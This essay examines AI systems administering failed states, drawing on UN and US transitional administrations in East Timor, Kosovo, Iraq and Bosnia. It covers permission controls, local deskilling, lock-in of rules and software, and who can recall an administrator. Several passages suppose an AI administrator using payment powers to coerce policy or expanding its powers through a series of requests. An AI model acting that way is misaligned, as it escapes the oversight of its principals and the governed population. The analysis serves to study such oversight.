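Software permissions can restrict an AI system more tightly than a mandate restricts a diplomat. Westendorp could interpret a vague clause about resolving difficulties as giving him the power to dismiss a mayor. An AI system without access to the personnel database cannot remove anyone from it, however broadly it interprets its instructions. If the permissions are secure, the system can get more power only by asking a human for it.

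This is a real advantage, but permissions control actions better than purposes. An AI system that may approve or delay payments could use that one permission to influate almost any policy. For example, it could hold back a district's road money until the district changed its land law, without accessing anything it wasn't authorized to use. A designer could require a published reason for every delay, but someone would have to read the reasons and judge whether they were honest.

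Limits on an AI system's permissions are weakest when the host government asks to loosen them. Suppose an AI system is running Bosnia's treasury in February 2026 and can move money only with the finance minister's signature. The minister refuses to sign, the election is eight months away, and the election commission asks the principal to accept the deputy minister's signature instead. The software would stop the system from making that change alone, but the principal would probably agree to it, as Schmidt did when he faced the real version of this problem. The next request might be to do without a signature altogether.

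An AI system could gain more powers through requests that are each lawful and sensible, without ever breaking a rule. The Peace Implementation Council strengthened the High Representative's office in much the same way between 1996 and 1997, each time because the existing powers had not been enough. Requiring permission would therefore move the decision about new powers from the administrator to the principal. That helps if the system is misaligned, since it cannot expand its own powers. It helps much less if the pressure comes from a deadlocked government and the principal wants the problem solved.

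It may also be unclear whether the host government has really asked for wider permissions. In a divided country one faction often gains from a stronger administrator and another loses, so a minister's request may be a way of defeating a rival. The principal could insist that parliament approve every extension and that each one expire after a few months, but a failed state may have no parliament.

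## Why did local government stay weak, and would AI rule weaken it further?

East Timor's government stayed weak partly because UN officials did much of the work themselves, hired capable Timorese for their own mission, and were slow to let Timorese leaders make decisions. An AI system would hardly compete with the government for local staff, and it might teach better than most UN officials did. But it could do nearly all of a ministry's work, which would leave few jobs where local people could learn to run the ministry.

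The likely result is dependency, in which local institutions cannot govern without the outside administrator. Dependency also makes recalling the administrator more disruptive, because services would stop.

### What the UN had to build on

After the violence of 1999, the UN began building a government in East Timor "virtually from scratch", in the words of The American Interest's *Dili in a Pickle* (2006). That description best fits the senior posts, since Indonesians had held most of them and had left. But according to Lemay-Hebert, the World Bank estimated that only 20–25% of civil servants had gone. Most lower-ranking staff were therefore still there, and the territory was not quite the "empty shell" that UN officials described.

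The UN's development agency, UNDP, warned in 1999 that the Timorese would have little patience with a fourth set of foreign administrators in sixty years. It advised the mission to make itself redundant as soon as possible, but Lemay-Hebert reports that the advice was never considered.

The officials did have a good reason to hurry, because people needed food, shelter and medical care at once, and some would have died waiting for Timorese officials to be able to provide them. Chesterman describes the dilemma at Dili's national hospital, which the International Committee of the Red Cross handed to the Timorese authorities almost a year before independence. If foreigners ran the hospital to a high standard, care might suddenly get worse when they left, but if they lowered the standard early, some patients it could have treated would suffer.

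Urgency explains less of what happened in the districts of Ermera and Liquiçá, where a UN takeover of aid distribution would not have fed anyone sooner. The Timorese resistance council was already helping to distribute aid in both districts, and in Ermera foreign aid groups had failed to organise the food supply. Leaked UN reports praised the council's work but recommended that the UN take over, and one said this was so that people would see the UN as "the administrative authority".

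### Foreigners doing the work

The UN had designed its mission using ordinary peacekeeping procedures. *Peacekeepers as nation-builders* (2001) lists the consequences: a short timetable, staff recruited centrally, no requirement for local expertise, and no provision for building local capacity. Sergio Vieira de Mello later said he had arrived with "a bunch of generalists" who had never worked in a government.

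In January 2000 the UN mission in East Timor had 174 professional staff in the capital and 17 in the country's thirteen districts. Jarat Chopra, who ran the office responsible for the districts, resigned that March over what he called "Stalinist" and "colonialist" practices by senior officials. Thirteen district administrators then signed a protest against autocratic decision-making. In *The UN and East Timor* (2001), Chopra described the transfer of authority to the districts as one of the mission's key experiments, and said that the Timorese suffered when it went wrong. In *Building State Failure in East Timor* (2002), he wrote that the UN had "given birth to a failed state".

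Chopra had lost an internal fight and gave that verdict in the year of independence, too early to know whether it was right. UNU-WIDER later judged East Timor a relative success and thought the mission had corrected its early exclusion of local people. Concentrating some staff in the capital was also defensible. In a World Bank review, *The East Timor Reconstruction Program*, Rohland (2002) called it critical to build central administrative functions early.

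Joel Beauvais offered a less personal explanation in *Benevolent Despotism* (2001). The mission had to govern East Timor while preparing the Timorese to govern it, and those tasks often conflicted. For example, an experienced foreign official can finish a payroll by Friday, while a trainee might take until the following Wednesday and pay some teachers twice. The trainee would then be able to do the next payroll, but with teachers waiting for their wages, most officials would do the work themselves.

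Transitional administrations usually compromised by pairing foreign staff with local ones. Chesterman says this mostly gave the local staff "extended opportunities to stand around and watch". Foreign staff who could do a job did not necessarily know how to teach it, and they usually worked in English.

The courts are a partial exception, because the UN appointed Timorese judges early. Candidates were so hard to find that foreign troops dropped leaflets from aircraft asking qualified people to come forward. In January 2005, after more than four years on probation, all 22 Timorese judges failed their evaluations, leaving four qualified judges, all foreigners. The Timorese judges had held real jobs throughout, so giving local people posts was not enough without good training. Meanwhile, most villagers took their disputes to chiefs and elders, as they always had. In a 2003 survey, 84% of people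 found that system easier to understand than the courts. The UN had reasons to be cautious about the system, particularly its treatment of women, but UN officials took more than a year to formally acknowledge that it existed.

### Two salaries in one family

*The Disparity Between UNTAET and E.Timorese*, a 2001 article in the Indonesian magazine Tempo, describes two brothers who worked in East Timor under the UN administration. Abe, who had dropped out of university, earned $4,000 a month, while the better-educated Mica earned $340 and foreigners' house servants earned about $200. The article attributes the brothers' pay gap to their passports. Abe had kept his Portuguese one, so he counted as international staff.

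Mica's local salary was still attractive in a very poor country, and aid agencies knew that such jobs could draw staff out of the ministries. To limit poaching, the UN mission and eight humanitarian agencies recommended a common pay range for Timorese staff, starting at 25,000 rupiah (about five Australian dollars) a day. Green Left's *Discrimination in East Timor*, an article in a left-wing Australian weekly, objected that the range applied even to a Timorese who ran an organisation. The objection is fair, but higher pay would have drawn more people away from the civil service.

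Many Timorese had studied at Indonesian universities, but not all of them had stayed. According to Devpolicy, the temporary contracts that the UN mission offered from mid-2000 also made qualified people hesitate to join the civil service, because they feared losing their jobs when the mission withdrew.

The new government could not have matched the UN's spending. La'o Hamutuk, a Timorese organisation that monitored the mission, put the mission's budget for the year from July 2000 at $563 million. The fund that paid for the Timorese administration received one of the smallest shares of the money spent in the country. In 2002 the new state had a budget of about $60 million and 10,000 public servants, according to Crisis Group.

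### Advice without decisions

Timorese leaders also got little practice making decisions. The resistance leader Xanana Gusmão, who sat on the mission's first consultative council, said its members were there "to put our rubber stamp on Sergio's regulations". Advisers do not have to choose between paying nurses and repairing a road, or defend that choice afterwards.

Vieira de Mello recognised the problem and, as unrest grew in the spring of 2000, sent about six trusted staff on a two-day retreat to redesign the mission. From July, Timorese ministers shared the cabinet with foreigners, the administration began recruiting thousands of Timorese civil servants, and some UN staff had Timorese bosses, reportedly for the first time in UN history. He said that the UN would no longer be a "punching bag" and that the Timorese would "share the blows".

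These ministers had little real power. An entirely Timorese cabinet took office only after the elections of August 2001 and had about eight months in office before independence. In May 2002 the Security Council authorised up to 100 foreign civilians to fill core posts in the new government, and the UN sought donors for about 200 other advisers. The 100 core posts were only about 1% of the public service, but they were in places such as the finance ministry and the courts, where a few absences could stop everyone else's work.

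Others blame the UN for leaving too early. The Foreign Service Journal quotes an American envoy who said in 2002 that the UN had provided the "training wheels" for a Timorese administration. It also reports that some development experts thought the commitment should have lasted far longer. Chesterman agrees that an early departure guarantees failure. But more years of UN rule would have helped only if Timorese officials had spent them doing the work. The mission could have given them more responsibility in 2000 and kept its advisers there until 2010.

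The violence of 2006 does not settle why local government stayed weak. It began with a dispute inside the army, and Crisis Group points to old rivalries among Timorese leaders that the UN never resolved. Crisis Group also found that the administration worked at a minimal level, partly because it brought back civil servants whom Indonesia had trained. The shortage of experienced managers in 1999 was probably the largest cause of weakness, and the UN's methods slowed the recovery from it.

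### What an AI system would change

An AI system would remove most of the wage problem. It would not need villas, drivers or interpreters, and it would not draw accountants away from the finance ministry with higher pay. Its supplier might hire the few local engineers, but that would be a much smaller loss.

An AI system could also provide patient teaching in every district office. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone et al., 2025) reports a trial in Nigeria that offered secondary school pupils six weeks of after-school sessions with an AI chatbot, under a teacher's guidance. They scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a final test than pupils who were not offered the sessions, which is a large gain for six weeks. However, the comparison group had no extra lessons, so some of the benefit may have come from the teachers or the additional time. The pupils also worked in English, and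 a chatbot would probably be much worse in Tetum.

The danger is that an AI system would do the work itself instead of recruiting local people. The UN mission in East Timor was so short of staff that it had to recruit Timorese, though it did so later than it should have. An AI system would have no such shortage in jobs that consist of reading, calculating and writing.

In a customs service, a new officer checks invoices, moves on to disputed valuations after a few years, and eventually supervises others. If an AI system checks the invoices from the first day, the service does not need new officers, so no human gains the experience to judge disputed valuations and those will go to the system too. After ten years, the country may have excellent customs revenue but nobody who knows how to value a shipment of used cars.

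Rich countries already show some signs of this. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, found a 16% relative fall in employment among early-career workers in the American jobs most exposed to AI, while employment of experienced workers held steady. Those firms still have experienced staff, whereas a collapsed state may have neither experienced nor junior staff.

People may also stop preparing for such careers before the jobs disappear. *Gradual Disempowerment* calls this "anticipatory disinvestment". Employers and workers have less reason to invest in learning a task that looks likely to be automated. Timorese graduates avoided jobs they expected to end with the UN mission. A student who expects software to run the finance ministry has a similar reason not to study public accounting.

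### Do people lose skills when AI helps them?

The best-known evidence comes from four colonoscopy centres in Poland that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) covered 19 experienced doctors there. They did not use the AI for every patient, so their unaided examinations could be compared between the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards.

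The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI, and tired or hurried doctors miss more. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. Even so, a fall of six percentage points among experienced specialists within three months is worrying, because it suggests officials who already know their jobs could lose some of their skill.

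Trials with learners bear more directly on a failed state, where few officials have skills to lose. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin of the AI company Anthropic randomly assigned 52 mostly junior programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. The AI group did not finish significantly faster, and averaged 50% on a quiz soon afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. Those who asked the assistant to explain things tended to score better than those who let it write the code, but the researchers did not randomise how people used it.

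A larger trial found that the harm depends on how the AI is set up. Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary school students different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students who used an ordinary chatbot did 48% better than the control group in practice but 17% worse in a later exam without AI. Those who used a version that withheld the answers and gave hints written with teachers' help did 127% better in practice and about the same as the control group in the exam. Very good work with an AI system's help is therefore poor evidence that an official could do the job alone.

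None of these studies followed civil servants or lasted for years, but they do suggest a precaution. A principal could reserve some work for people, for example by having customs officers value one shipment in five before seeing the system's answer. The country would then keep some practised officers, and the principal could measure whether they were improving.

The work reserved for local staff would be slower and contain more mistakes. In customs this would cost money, but in a hospital it would leave patients worse off, the same dilemma the Red Cross faced in Dili. The pressure to let the AI system take over the reserved cases would be strongest where errors do the most harm, and those may be the jobs a country most needs its own people to know how to do.

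### A government that does not need its people

An AI system could weaken a country even if its officials were well trained. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a government has less reason to serve its people when it no longer needs their work or taxes. The paper compares such a government to "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income and can buy the loyalty of powerful groups without taxing everyone else.

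Aid-funded administrations are a useful test because they did not depend on local taxes either. In East Timor, the UN introduced a 10% tax on services such as hotels, bars and restaurants in July 2000, according to La'o Hamutuk, but foreign governments paid for nearly everything. In Kosovo, satisfaction with the UN mission fell from 63.8% in the autumn of 2002 to 20.7% in early 2004, according to surveys cited by Lemay-Hebert. The mission did not depend on local approval for its income, and it changed its approach only after the riots of March 2004.

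East Timor is more encouraging. Vieira de Mello had lost no tax revenue, but he changed his policy within a year because Timorese leaders were protesting, his own staff were resigning and the UN's reputation was at stake. A government can therefore have reasons to listen to people even when it doesn't need their money. But an AI system would have no staff to resign, and a supplier on another continent might care less about its reputation in a poor country than the UN did.

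An experiment in the Democratic Republic of the Congo supports the link between taxes and political voice. *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020), by the economist Jonathan Weigel, studies a city where the government randomly chose which neighbourhoods to visit in a property tax campaign. The share of owners who paid rose from 0.1% to 11.6%. Residents of the taxed neighbourhoods were also about five percentage points more likely to attend a public meeting or submit an evaluation of the government, even though most of them did not pay the tax.

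The comparison with oil states is more disputed. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make them less democratic. Other political scientists replied that the effect appeared only after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries. East Timor is a counterexample to the simplest version of the theory, since it had saved $10.2 billion by 2012, mostly from oil and gas, and has continued to hold competitive elections. However, its government still needed people to teach, keep order and run the ministries. An AI system could take over some of that work, so experience with oil may understate the risk.

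As a remedy, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a surcharge on the use of AI models, collected in the country where people use them. They accept the rentier-state argument but exaggerate it by saying that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman, both high-income countries, live in abject poverty. A surcharge could give a poor government money that would otherwise go abroad, but few people in a collapsed state would be buying AI services. The surcharge would also do little to make the government depend on its citizens' work, a dependence that *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts will disappear.

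The argument may apply less to an AI system than to a human government. Ministers need money and support to stay in office, so their incentives matter a great deal. An AI system's aims come mainly from its training, and a well-aligned one might serve people who could offer it nothing. The incentives of whoever controls the system would still matter, since a donor or developer could retrain it to spend less on those people.

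A principal might try to restore the link by making the administration depend on local taxes. That would work less well if an AI system ran the payment network and deducted the tax automatically, because people who cannot refuse to pay have much less to bargain with. The tax collectors in the Congo, by contrast, had to go door to door, and most owners did not pay.

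## Why did administrators' laws outlast them, and would an AI system's?

Many of the administrators' laws outlasted them because a law stays in force until someone decides to repeal it. Others lasted because a group that benefited could block any change, or because people had made investments that depended on them. An AI system's rules could persist for the same reasons. They might also be harder to remove, since software would apply them automatically and perhaps nobody in the country would know how to rewrite it.

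Lock-in means that rules or systems persist because changing them has become too difficult or because someone can block the change. A law that survives because most people like it is not locked in, although it can look the same from outside.

### Iraq's hundred orders

Paul Bremer, the American who headed the Coalition Provisional Authority, made law in Iraq by signing orders. The Authority's *CPA Official Documents* lists them from Order 1 in May 2003 to Order 100 on 28 June 2004, the day the Authority dissolved, with no Order 85. Their subjects include the Baath Party, patents, the central bank and the traffic code.

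Bremer signed orders faster as the occupation neared its end. He had issued 64 by 14 March 2004, according to his cable to Washington, *Promulgation of Coalition Provisional Authority (CPA) Orders During Remainder of Occupation* (2004). He issued the other 35, more than a third of the total, in the last fifteen weeks.

Before the handover, Nathan Brown reported for the Carnegie Endowment that the Authority had drafted most of its orders in secret and issued nearly all of them in English, with Arabic translations appearing only after the orders took effect. Ayatollah Ali al-Sistani, Iraq's most influential Shia cleric, had already said that the next government should not feel bound by decisions made under occupation.

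The orders legally bound the next government because Article 26 of the interim constitution of March 2004 kept them in force until Iraqi legislation rescinded or amended them. Coalition Provisional Authority (2004) repeated the rule in Order 100. The permanent constitution of 2005 annulled the interim one but kept existing laws in force until they were annulled or amended. The Authority's list marks eleven orders that it had rescinded itself, so Iraq inherited 88, some of which only amended others.

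This legal default is ordinary and mostly useful, because a country that lost all its laws on the day of a handover would have no rules for its banks or courts. It also preserves old rules regardless of who wrote them. Shafaq News' *Legacy of Saddam-Era* reports that legal experts estimate 5,903 decisions of Saddam Hussein's Revolutionary Command Council are still in force. Iraq has kept far more of its dictator's decrees than of Bremer's orders, so the orders probably didn't survive because of anything special about the occupation.

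The orders also had less force in practice than on paper. Global Justice Project: Iraq's *Status of Coalition Provisional Authority Regulations, Orders, Memoranda and Notices* quotes Ali Allawi, a former finance minister, who wrote that judges were reluctant to apply the more controversial ones and left a number of them "to gather dust". Officials in the Kurdistan Region mostly did not recognise the orders. Iraqi law books print them, but usually separately from the laws they amended.

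### Four orders after the handover

Order 39 opened most of the economy outside oil, banking and insurance to foreign investors. Iraq's parliament revoked it in a 2006 investment law (available in the *Investment Laws Navigator*, a database run by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency). But Iraqi lawmakers wanted much of the order's policy, so the new law also encouraged foreign investment and let investors take their profits out of the country.

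The 2006 law also let any project approved under earlier laws keep its exemptions until they expired. This is lock-in through investment, since a government finds it harder to change the terms for people who have already built a factory than for newcomers. The effect here was modest because the exemptions had an end date.

Order 64 lasted longer. Before the invasion, Iraqi law had barred most foreigners from owning companies. The order changed that in March 2004, and the Republic of Iraq's *Law No. 21 of 1997 (as amended in 2004)* let foreigners found companies and own shares on the same terms as Iraqis. Parliament ended those equal terms in September 2019 by requiring Iraqis to hold at least 51% of the capital, as Norri (2019) explains in *New Amendment to the Iraqi Companies Law No 21 of 1997*. The Kurdistan Region has not adopted this rule and still allows full foreign ownership, according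 to Al-Janabi and Akrawi (2025) in *Corporate Governance 2025*.

Parliament needed only an ordinary law to undo Order 64, yet took fifteen years to pass one. The delay alone doesn't show whether parliament was content with the order or had more urgent business during an insurgency and a war against Islamic State.

Order 17 is a clearer case of lock-in. It made foreign contractors immune from Iraqi courts for acts under their contracts, and Bremer issued a revised version the day before the Authority dissolved. Gibson Dunn (2008), an American law firm, advised that the immunity would last until Iraq's government revoked or superseded it. In September 2007, guards from the American company Blackwater shot dead 17 civilians in Baghdad. The following month, Iraq's cabinet approved a bill to end the immunity, but contractors kept it for another fourteen months.

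Contractors' immunity under Order 17 ended on 1 January 2009, under an agreement with the United States. Iraqi officials had reportedly refused to sign unless the immunity was removed (Government Executive, *Loss of legal immunity will change landscape for contractors in Iraq*, 2008). They could insist because the UN mandate for the foreign troops expired on 31 December 2008 (Congressional Research Service, *Private Security Contractors in Iraq and Afghanistan*), and the Americans needed a new legal basis to stay. Parliament had the legal power to repeal Order 17 at any time, but the United States benefited from the order and supplied most of Iraq's foreign troops, which gave it something close to a veto.

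Order 65, which created a commission to regulate broadcasting and telecommunications, let the head of the Authority choose the commission's director and board. The commission still operates under the order, so the prime minister has taken over that power, according to the Washington Institute's *Profile*. Shafaq News' *Iraq bans media figures, orders Al-Arabiya report removal* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the commission banned one media figure for 90 days and another for 30, and threatened legal action under Order 65 against anyone who did not comply. In *CMC is committing gross violations against Iraqi media*, the Press Freedom Advocacy Association in Iraq objects that the commission's chief has claimed powers that even Bremer's order did not give him.

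Bremer needed a quick way to appoint a regulator and did not have to answer to Iraqi voters for it. After he left, the power of appointment was useful to his successors, and a prime minister has little reason to ask parliament to remove it. Something similar could happen even if an AI system left office on time, because any power it had held without supervision would pass to the next government unless somebody abolished it first.

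Other orders survived for better reasons. Order 43 replaced banknotes that carried Saddam's portrait, and few Iraqis wanted the old notes back. Boorstin, an American critic, complained that the Authority was leaving behind 947 pages of orders, including one requiring drivers to keep both hands on the steering wheel. But he called many of the orders positive, citing the inspectors general in the ministries as an example.

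### Bosnia's constitution

An international court has ruled that part of Bosnia's constitution is discriminatory, but politicians have still been unable to change it. The constitution, which is Annex 4 of the Dayton peace agreement, reserves the three seats in the country's presidency for one Bosniak, one Croat and one Serb, and the 15 seats in parliament's upper chamber for five members of each group. Everyone else is classed as "Others" and cannot hold these posts.

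Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, took Bosnia to the European Court of Human Rights. In December 2009, in *Sejdić and Finci v. Bosnia and Herzegovina*, the court ruled that excluding them was unlawful discrimination. It accepted that the rules had helped to end a brutal war, but found that this no longer justified shutting citizens out completely. By mid-2025 Bosnia had still not amended its constitution, and had held four more general elections under the same rules.

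An amendment needs a two-thirds majority in parliament's lower house and the approval of the upper house. The upper house cannot meet unless at least three Bosniak, three Croat and three Serb delegates attend, so three delegates from any one group can block an amendment by staying away. These delegates owe their seats to the rules that an amendment would change.

Reform has stalled partly out of self-interest, but also because the parties disagree about how to elect the presidency. In one half of Bosnia, Bosniaks and Croats vote on the same ballot for their two members of the presidency, and Bosniaks are far more numerous. The main Croat party fears that Bosniak voters will choose the Croat member, and says they have already done so several times. It wants any reform to fix this too, but the main Bosniak parties reject its proposals, saying they would deepen ethnic division. An earlier, broader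 set of amendments failed by two votes in April 2006, partly because a Bosniak party thought they did not go far enough.

Outside pressure has not broken the deadlock. The European Union made closer ties conditional on progress on the judgment, but from late 2014 it gave priority to economic reforms. High Representatives imposed hundreds of decisions under the Bonn powers but never used them to rewrite the state constitution.

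In Iraq, the administrators' rules lasted long after they left because nobody got round to repealing them. Bosnia's politicians have repeatedly tried to repeal theirs, but a veto has stopped them. Giving armed groups a veto may be the only way to end a war, so a ceasefire can require this kind of lock-in. But the people it later harms, such as Sejdić and Finci, had no part in the agreement.

### What an AI system would leave behind

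The legal default would matter more after an AI administration because there would probably be many more rules. If an AI system issued 10,000 rules in five years and the parliament that replaced it could review 200 a year, the review would take 50 years, and unreviewed rules would remain law in the meantime.

A mandate could instead make each rule lapse two years after the handover unless parliament adopted it. In Iraq, that would have ended the contractors' immunity in the summer of 2006, before the Blackwater shooting. It would also have ended the banking law unless parliament had managed to renew it during a civil war. But parliament would probably have renewed everything in one vote. An AI system could reduce the work of reviewing each rule by explaining its rules and drafting repeals, but lawmakers would then be relying on the outgoing ruler's account of its own laws.

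Software would also remove an informal way of getting rid of bad rules. Some of Bremer's orders had no effect because Iraqi judges ignored them. If an AI system calculated customs duties or approved licences, it would apply an unpopular rule to every case until someone changed the program. Ports could keep charging a duty after parliament had repealed it.

After a handover, a new land ministry also needs records of who owns each field. If an AI system had compiled the land register from scanned deeds, satellite images and interviews, and stored it in a form only the system could search, officials would have to keep the system running to settle a boundary dispute. Regular copies in ordinary formats, including paper, would prevent this fairly easily, but somebody would have to check that the copies were complete.

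A benefits programme that relies on a model would be harder to hand over to a new government. Suppose the law promises money to "families in need", and a model identifies them from phone records, earlier payments and photographs of roofs. A new government that wants to give more to widows can amend the law in a day, but its officials may not know what the model already takes into account, and they may lack the data and specialists to build another. They could ask the AI system to make the change, but they would have to trust it to do so correctly.

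The government could still scrap the model and pay every family with young children the same amount. Some poor families would lose money, some comfortable ones would gain, and the total cost might rise. A government with enough money and political courage could escape the lock-in this way. But families who stood to lose would object, as Iraq's investors would have if parliament had cancelled their exemptions.

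An AI system could also become part of a bargain like Bosnia's. Three armed factions that distrust each other might agree to let a particular model divide the country's oil revenue, because none of them would accept a rival's accountant. Each would then want a veto over replacing or retraining the model, since a different version might give it less. If the supplier stopped maintaining the model ten years later, a routine upgrade would reopen the peace settlement. Negotiators could lower that risk by putting the revenue formula in the agreement and using the model only to apply it, so that any competent accountant could check the result.

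### The British Post Office and Horizon

A rich country with working courts can also find it hard to stop using a supplier's system. From 1999 Britain's state-owned Post Office equipped its branches with Horizon, an accounting system supplied by a company that became part of Fujitsu. When Horizon showed money missing from a branch, the Post Office usually held the person running the branch responsible. Courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud or false accounting, in many cases relying on Horizon's figures.

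The accused could do little to show that the software was wrong, because they could not inspect it and even the Post Office had to ask Fujitsu for the detailed records. The law presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence otherwise. In December 2019, in a case brought by 555 claimants, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could and did cause false shortfalls.

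Even then, the Post Office had not managed to replace Horizon. In 2022 it abandoned a plan to move the system to Amazon's cloud. The estimated cost of a new system reportedly rose from £180 million to about £1.1 billion. Branches were still using Horizon in 2025, by which time Fujitsu was reportedly reluctant to go on running it. Horizon stayed because thousands of branches needed a working system every morning and no replacement was ready. No veto protected it, and neither the Post Office nor Fujitsu seems to have wanted it.

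Horizon was not an AI system, and the Post Office made its problems much worse by denying them for years. But a failed state would have fewer ways than Britain to uncover such errors, since it would lack independent courts, specialist journalists and the money for a long lawsuit. It would also have few officials able to build a replacement, particularly if they had left the work to the AI system for years.

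### Could AI preserve a government for millions of years?

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could preserve institutions for far longer than people can. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do almost any mental work that humans can.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman start from why human institutions change. Founders die, their successors want different things, and later generations read the same text differently. Digital information can survive without loss because errors in one copy can be corrected from the others. An institution could therefore store a written charter and also AI systems that understood its founders' aims in detail. If its working systems began to drift, it could consult the stored ones or restart from them. They conclude that such an institution could pursue the same aims for millions of years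 if it also had enough power to defeat any outside threat. They imagine most of the world's military and economic powers agreeing to create it.

The philosopher William MacAskill develops the argument in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He adds other ways decisions made this century might become permanent, including much longer human lives, which would let individual rulers stay in power, and military technology that favours defenders.

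An AI system governing one poor country would not meet the condition about power, because a stronger state could cut off its computers. But the part about drift could apply on a smaller scale. Iraqi judges and prime ministers each interpreted Bremer's orders differently. An AI system regularly restored from the same stored version would keep interpreting its mandate as it did on the first day, even if the country had changed completely.

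People might also come to agree with the system. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), by Tianyi Qiu and colleagues, proposes that chatbots learn opinions from people and then reinforce them in their users, whose writing trains the next chatbots. They found that the range of ideas in users' messages to ChatGPT narrowed after new versions were released. Other changes at the same time could explain this, so the finding is suggestive at most. If the effect is real, it complicates the distinction between a rule that is locked in and one that people want. Citizens who had learned about their tax rules mainly from the AI system that administered them might sincerely prefer to keep those rules.

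One reply is that software is much easier to copy, replace and rewrite than a constitution. Developers retire AI models after a few years or less, without the two-thirds majority that amending a constitution often requires. A government can test a new system alongside the old one before switching, which it cannot do with a constitution. AI tools that write code should also make it cheaper to replace old programs, including ones whose authors have left.

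The reply is right about what is technically possible, but governments often do not take advantage of it. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton calculated in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) that constitutions written since 1789 had lasted 19 years on average. The US tax agency still keeps taxpayers' accounts on a system that dates from the 1960s. One system proves little about software in general, but it shows that a program can outlive most constitutions if enough depends on it.

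Users can resist the removal of software too. When OpenAI removed its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many people complained that the company restored it for paying customers within days. People whose pensions or land titles depended on a particular model would have much stronger reasons to object than people who had lost a chatbot they liked, and a new government might put off replacing it until after the next election.

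## Who could recall the administrators, and who could recall an AI system?

Foreign governments could recall the administrators, but the people living under them could not. Outside control of the appointments, the money and usually the troops worked as a safeguard only when those governments agreed. In Bosnia, they planned to close the High Representative's office in 2007, but it is still open.

More parties could switch off an AI system governing a failed state than could recall a transitional administrator. The system's developer, the company renting out the computers, a foreign government and the host government might each be able to do it alone. Most of these parties would have no duty to ask the population first. Switching the system off also would not give the country another way to pay its teachers.

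### Answering to governments abroad

Transitional administrators were accountable to the states or organisations that appointed them. The head of UNMIK answered to the UN Secretary-General and the Security Council, and Paul Bremer in Iraq answered to the US government. Kosovars and Iraqis could protest but could not vote these administrators out.

Accountability to the appointing government sometimes shortened an administration. In September 2003 Bremer published a seven-step plan under which Iraqis would write and approve a constitution before they regained sovereignty. The US government dropped the plan two months later and settled on a handover in June 2004. Ayatollah al-Sistani had objected to a constitution written by unelected people, and an American election was a year away. Pressure from inside Iraq therefore worked partly because the US government already wanted to leave.

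It gave much less protection to people whom no powerful government cared about. In 1999 UNMIK began housing several hundred displaced Roma in camps near a lead smelter in northern Kosovo, and some families stayed for more than ten years. The mission's own human rights panel found in 2016 that UNMIK had violated their rights, and recommended compensation. The findings were not binding, and the UN instead announced a voluntary fund for community projects. No member of the Security Council had much reason to insist on more.

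An AI system's principals would have the same blind spot. A donor might quickly notice that the system was wasting the donor's money, but might learn only years later, if ever, that it had sent a small minority to live on poisoned land.

### What happens when nobody decides

The wording of a mandate determines what happens if the principals cannot agree. Resolution 1244 set up the Kosovo mission for an initial twelve months, "to continue thereafter unless the Security Council decides otherwise". Resolution 1272 set up the East Timor mission only until 31 January 2001, so the Council had to renew it. It did so twice, the second time until independence day on 20 May 2002. The Board of Peace's authority in Gaza also has an end date, 31 December 2027.

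A Council decision needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members. A single veto could therefore keep the Kosovo mission going, but could have ended the one in East Timor. In 1993, the lawyer David Caron called the power to block an ending the "reverse veto".

An invented example shows how much it matters whether a mission continues or expires by default. Suppose five members each hold a veto, and each independently has a 70% chance of wanting the mission to end. If ending it requires all five to agree, the probability that it ends is 0.7^5, or about 17%. If the mission instead expires unless all five agree to renew it, the probability that it survives is 0.3^5, or about 0.2%, so it ends with a probability of about 99.8%. With the same opinions, a simple majority vote would end the mission about 84% of the time.

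Real governments do not form their opinions independently. If the five members always agreed with each other, the mission would have a 70% chance of ending under either rule. The default therefore matters most when the members are divided. They agreed on independence for East Timor, so the Council would probably have ended the mission there at about the same time even with Kosovo's wording. They did not agree on Kosovo, where the United States has called for UNMIK to close, while Russia, which supports Serbia's claim to the territory, wants the mission to continue.

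An expiry date has a drawback, because it can end a mission that almost everyone wants. If each of the five permanent members independently had a 10% chance of wanting the mission to end, it would expire about 41% of the time. In February 1999 China vetoed the renewal of a UN force that had helped keep the peace in Macedonia. China said the force had done its job, but Macedonia had recognised Taiwan a month earlier.

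Security Council members can also bargain over a mandate's renewal. In Bosnia, the High Representative's mandate has no end date, but the Council has to reauthorise the EU's peacekeeping force every year. In November 2021 Russia let the force continue only after the other members removed any mention of the High Representative from the resolution. In the autumn of 2026 the Council unanimously renewed the force for another year, 24 Chasa reported, even though Russia and China again questioned whether the High Representative's office should exist. The expiry date gave Russia some influence over the force every year, but Russia had no equivalent way to close the office.

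### The conditions for closing the office in Bosnia

The governments overseeing the High Representative act through the Steering Board of the Peace Implementation Council. The Slovenian article *V BiH imenovali začasnega visokega predstavnika* lists the board's members as the United States, the EU, Russia, Britain, Germany, France, Italy, Canada, Japan and Turkey (for the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation). Russia no longer takes part.

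In June 2006 the Board announced that the office would close a year later. In early 2007 it postponed the closure to June 2008 because it thought Bosnia was not ready. In February 2008 it replaced the closure date with five objectives and two conditions, known as "5+2".

The five objectives are:

- a lasting division of state property between the levels of government
- the same for property used by the military
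- completion of the international ruling on Brčko
- sustainable public finances
- a firmly established rule of law

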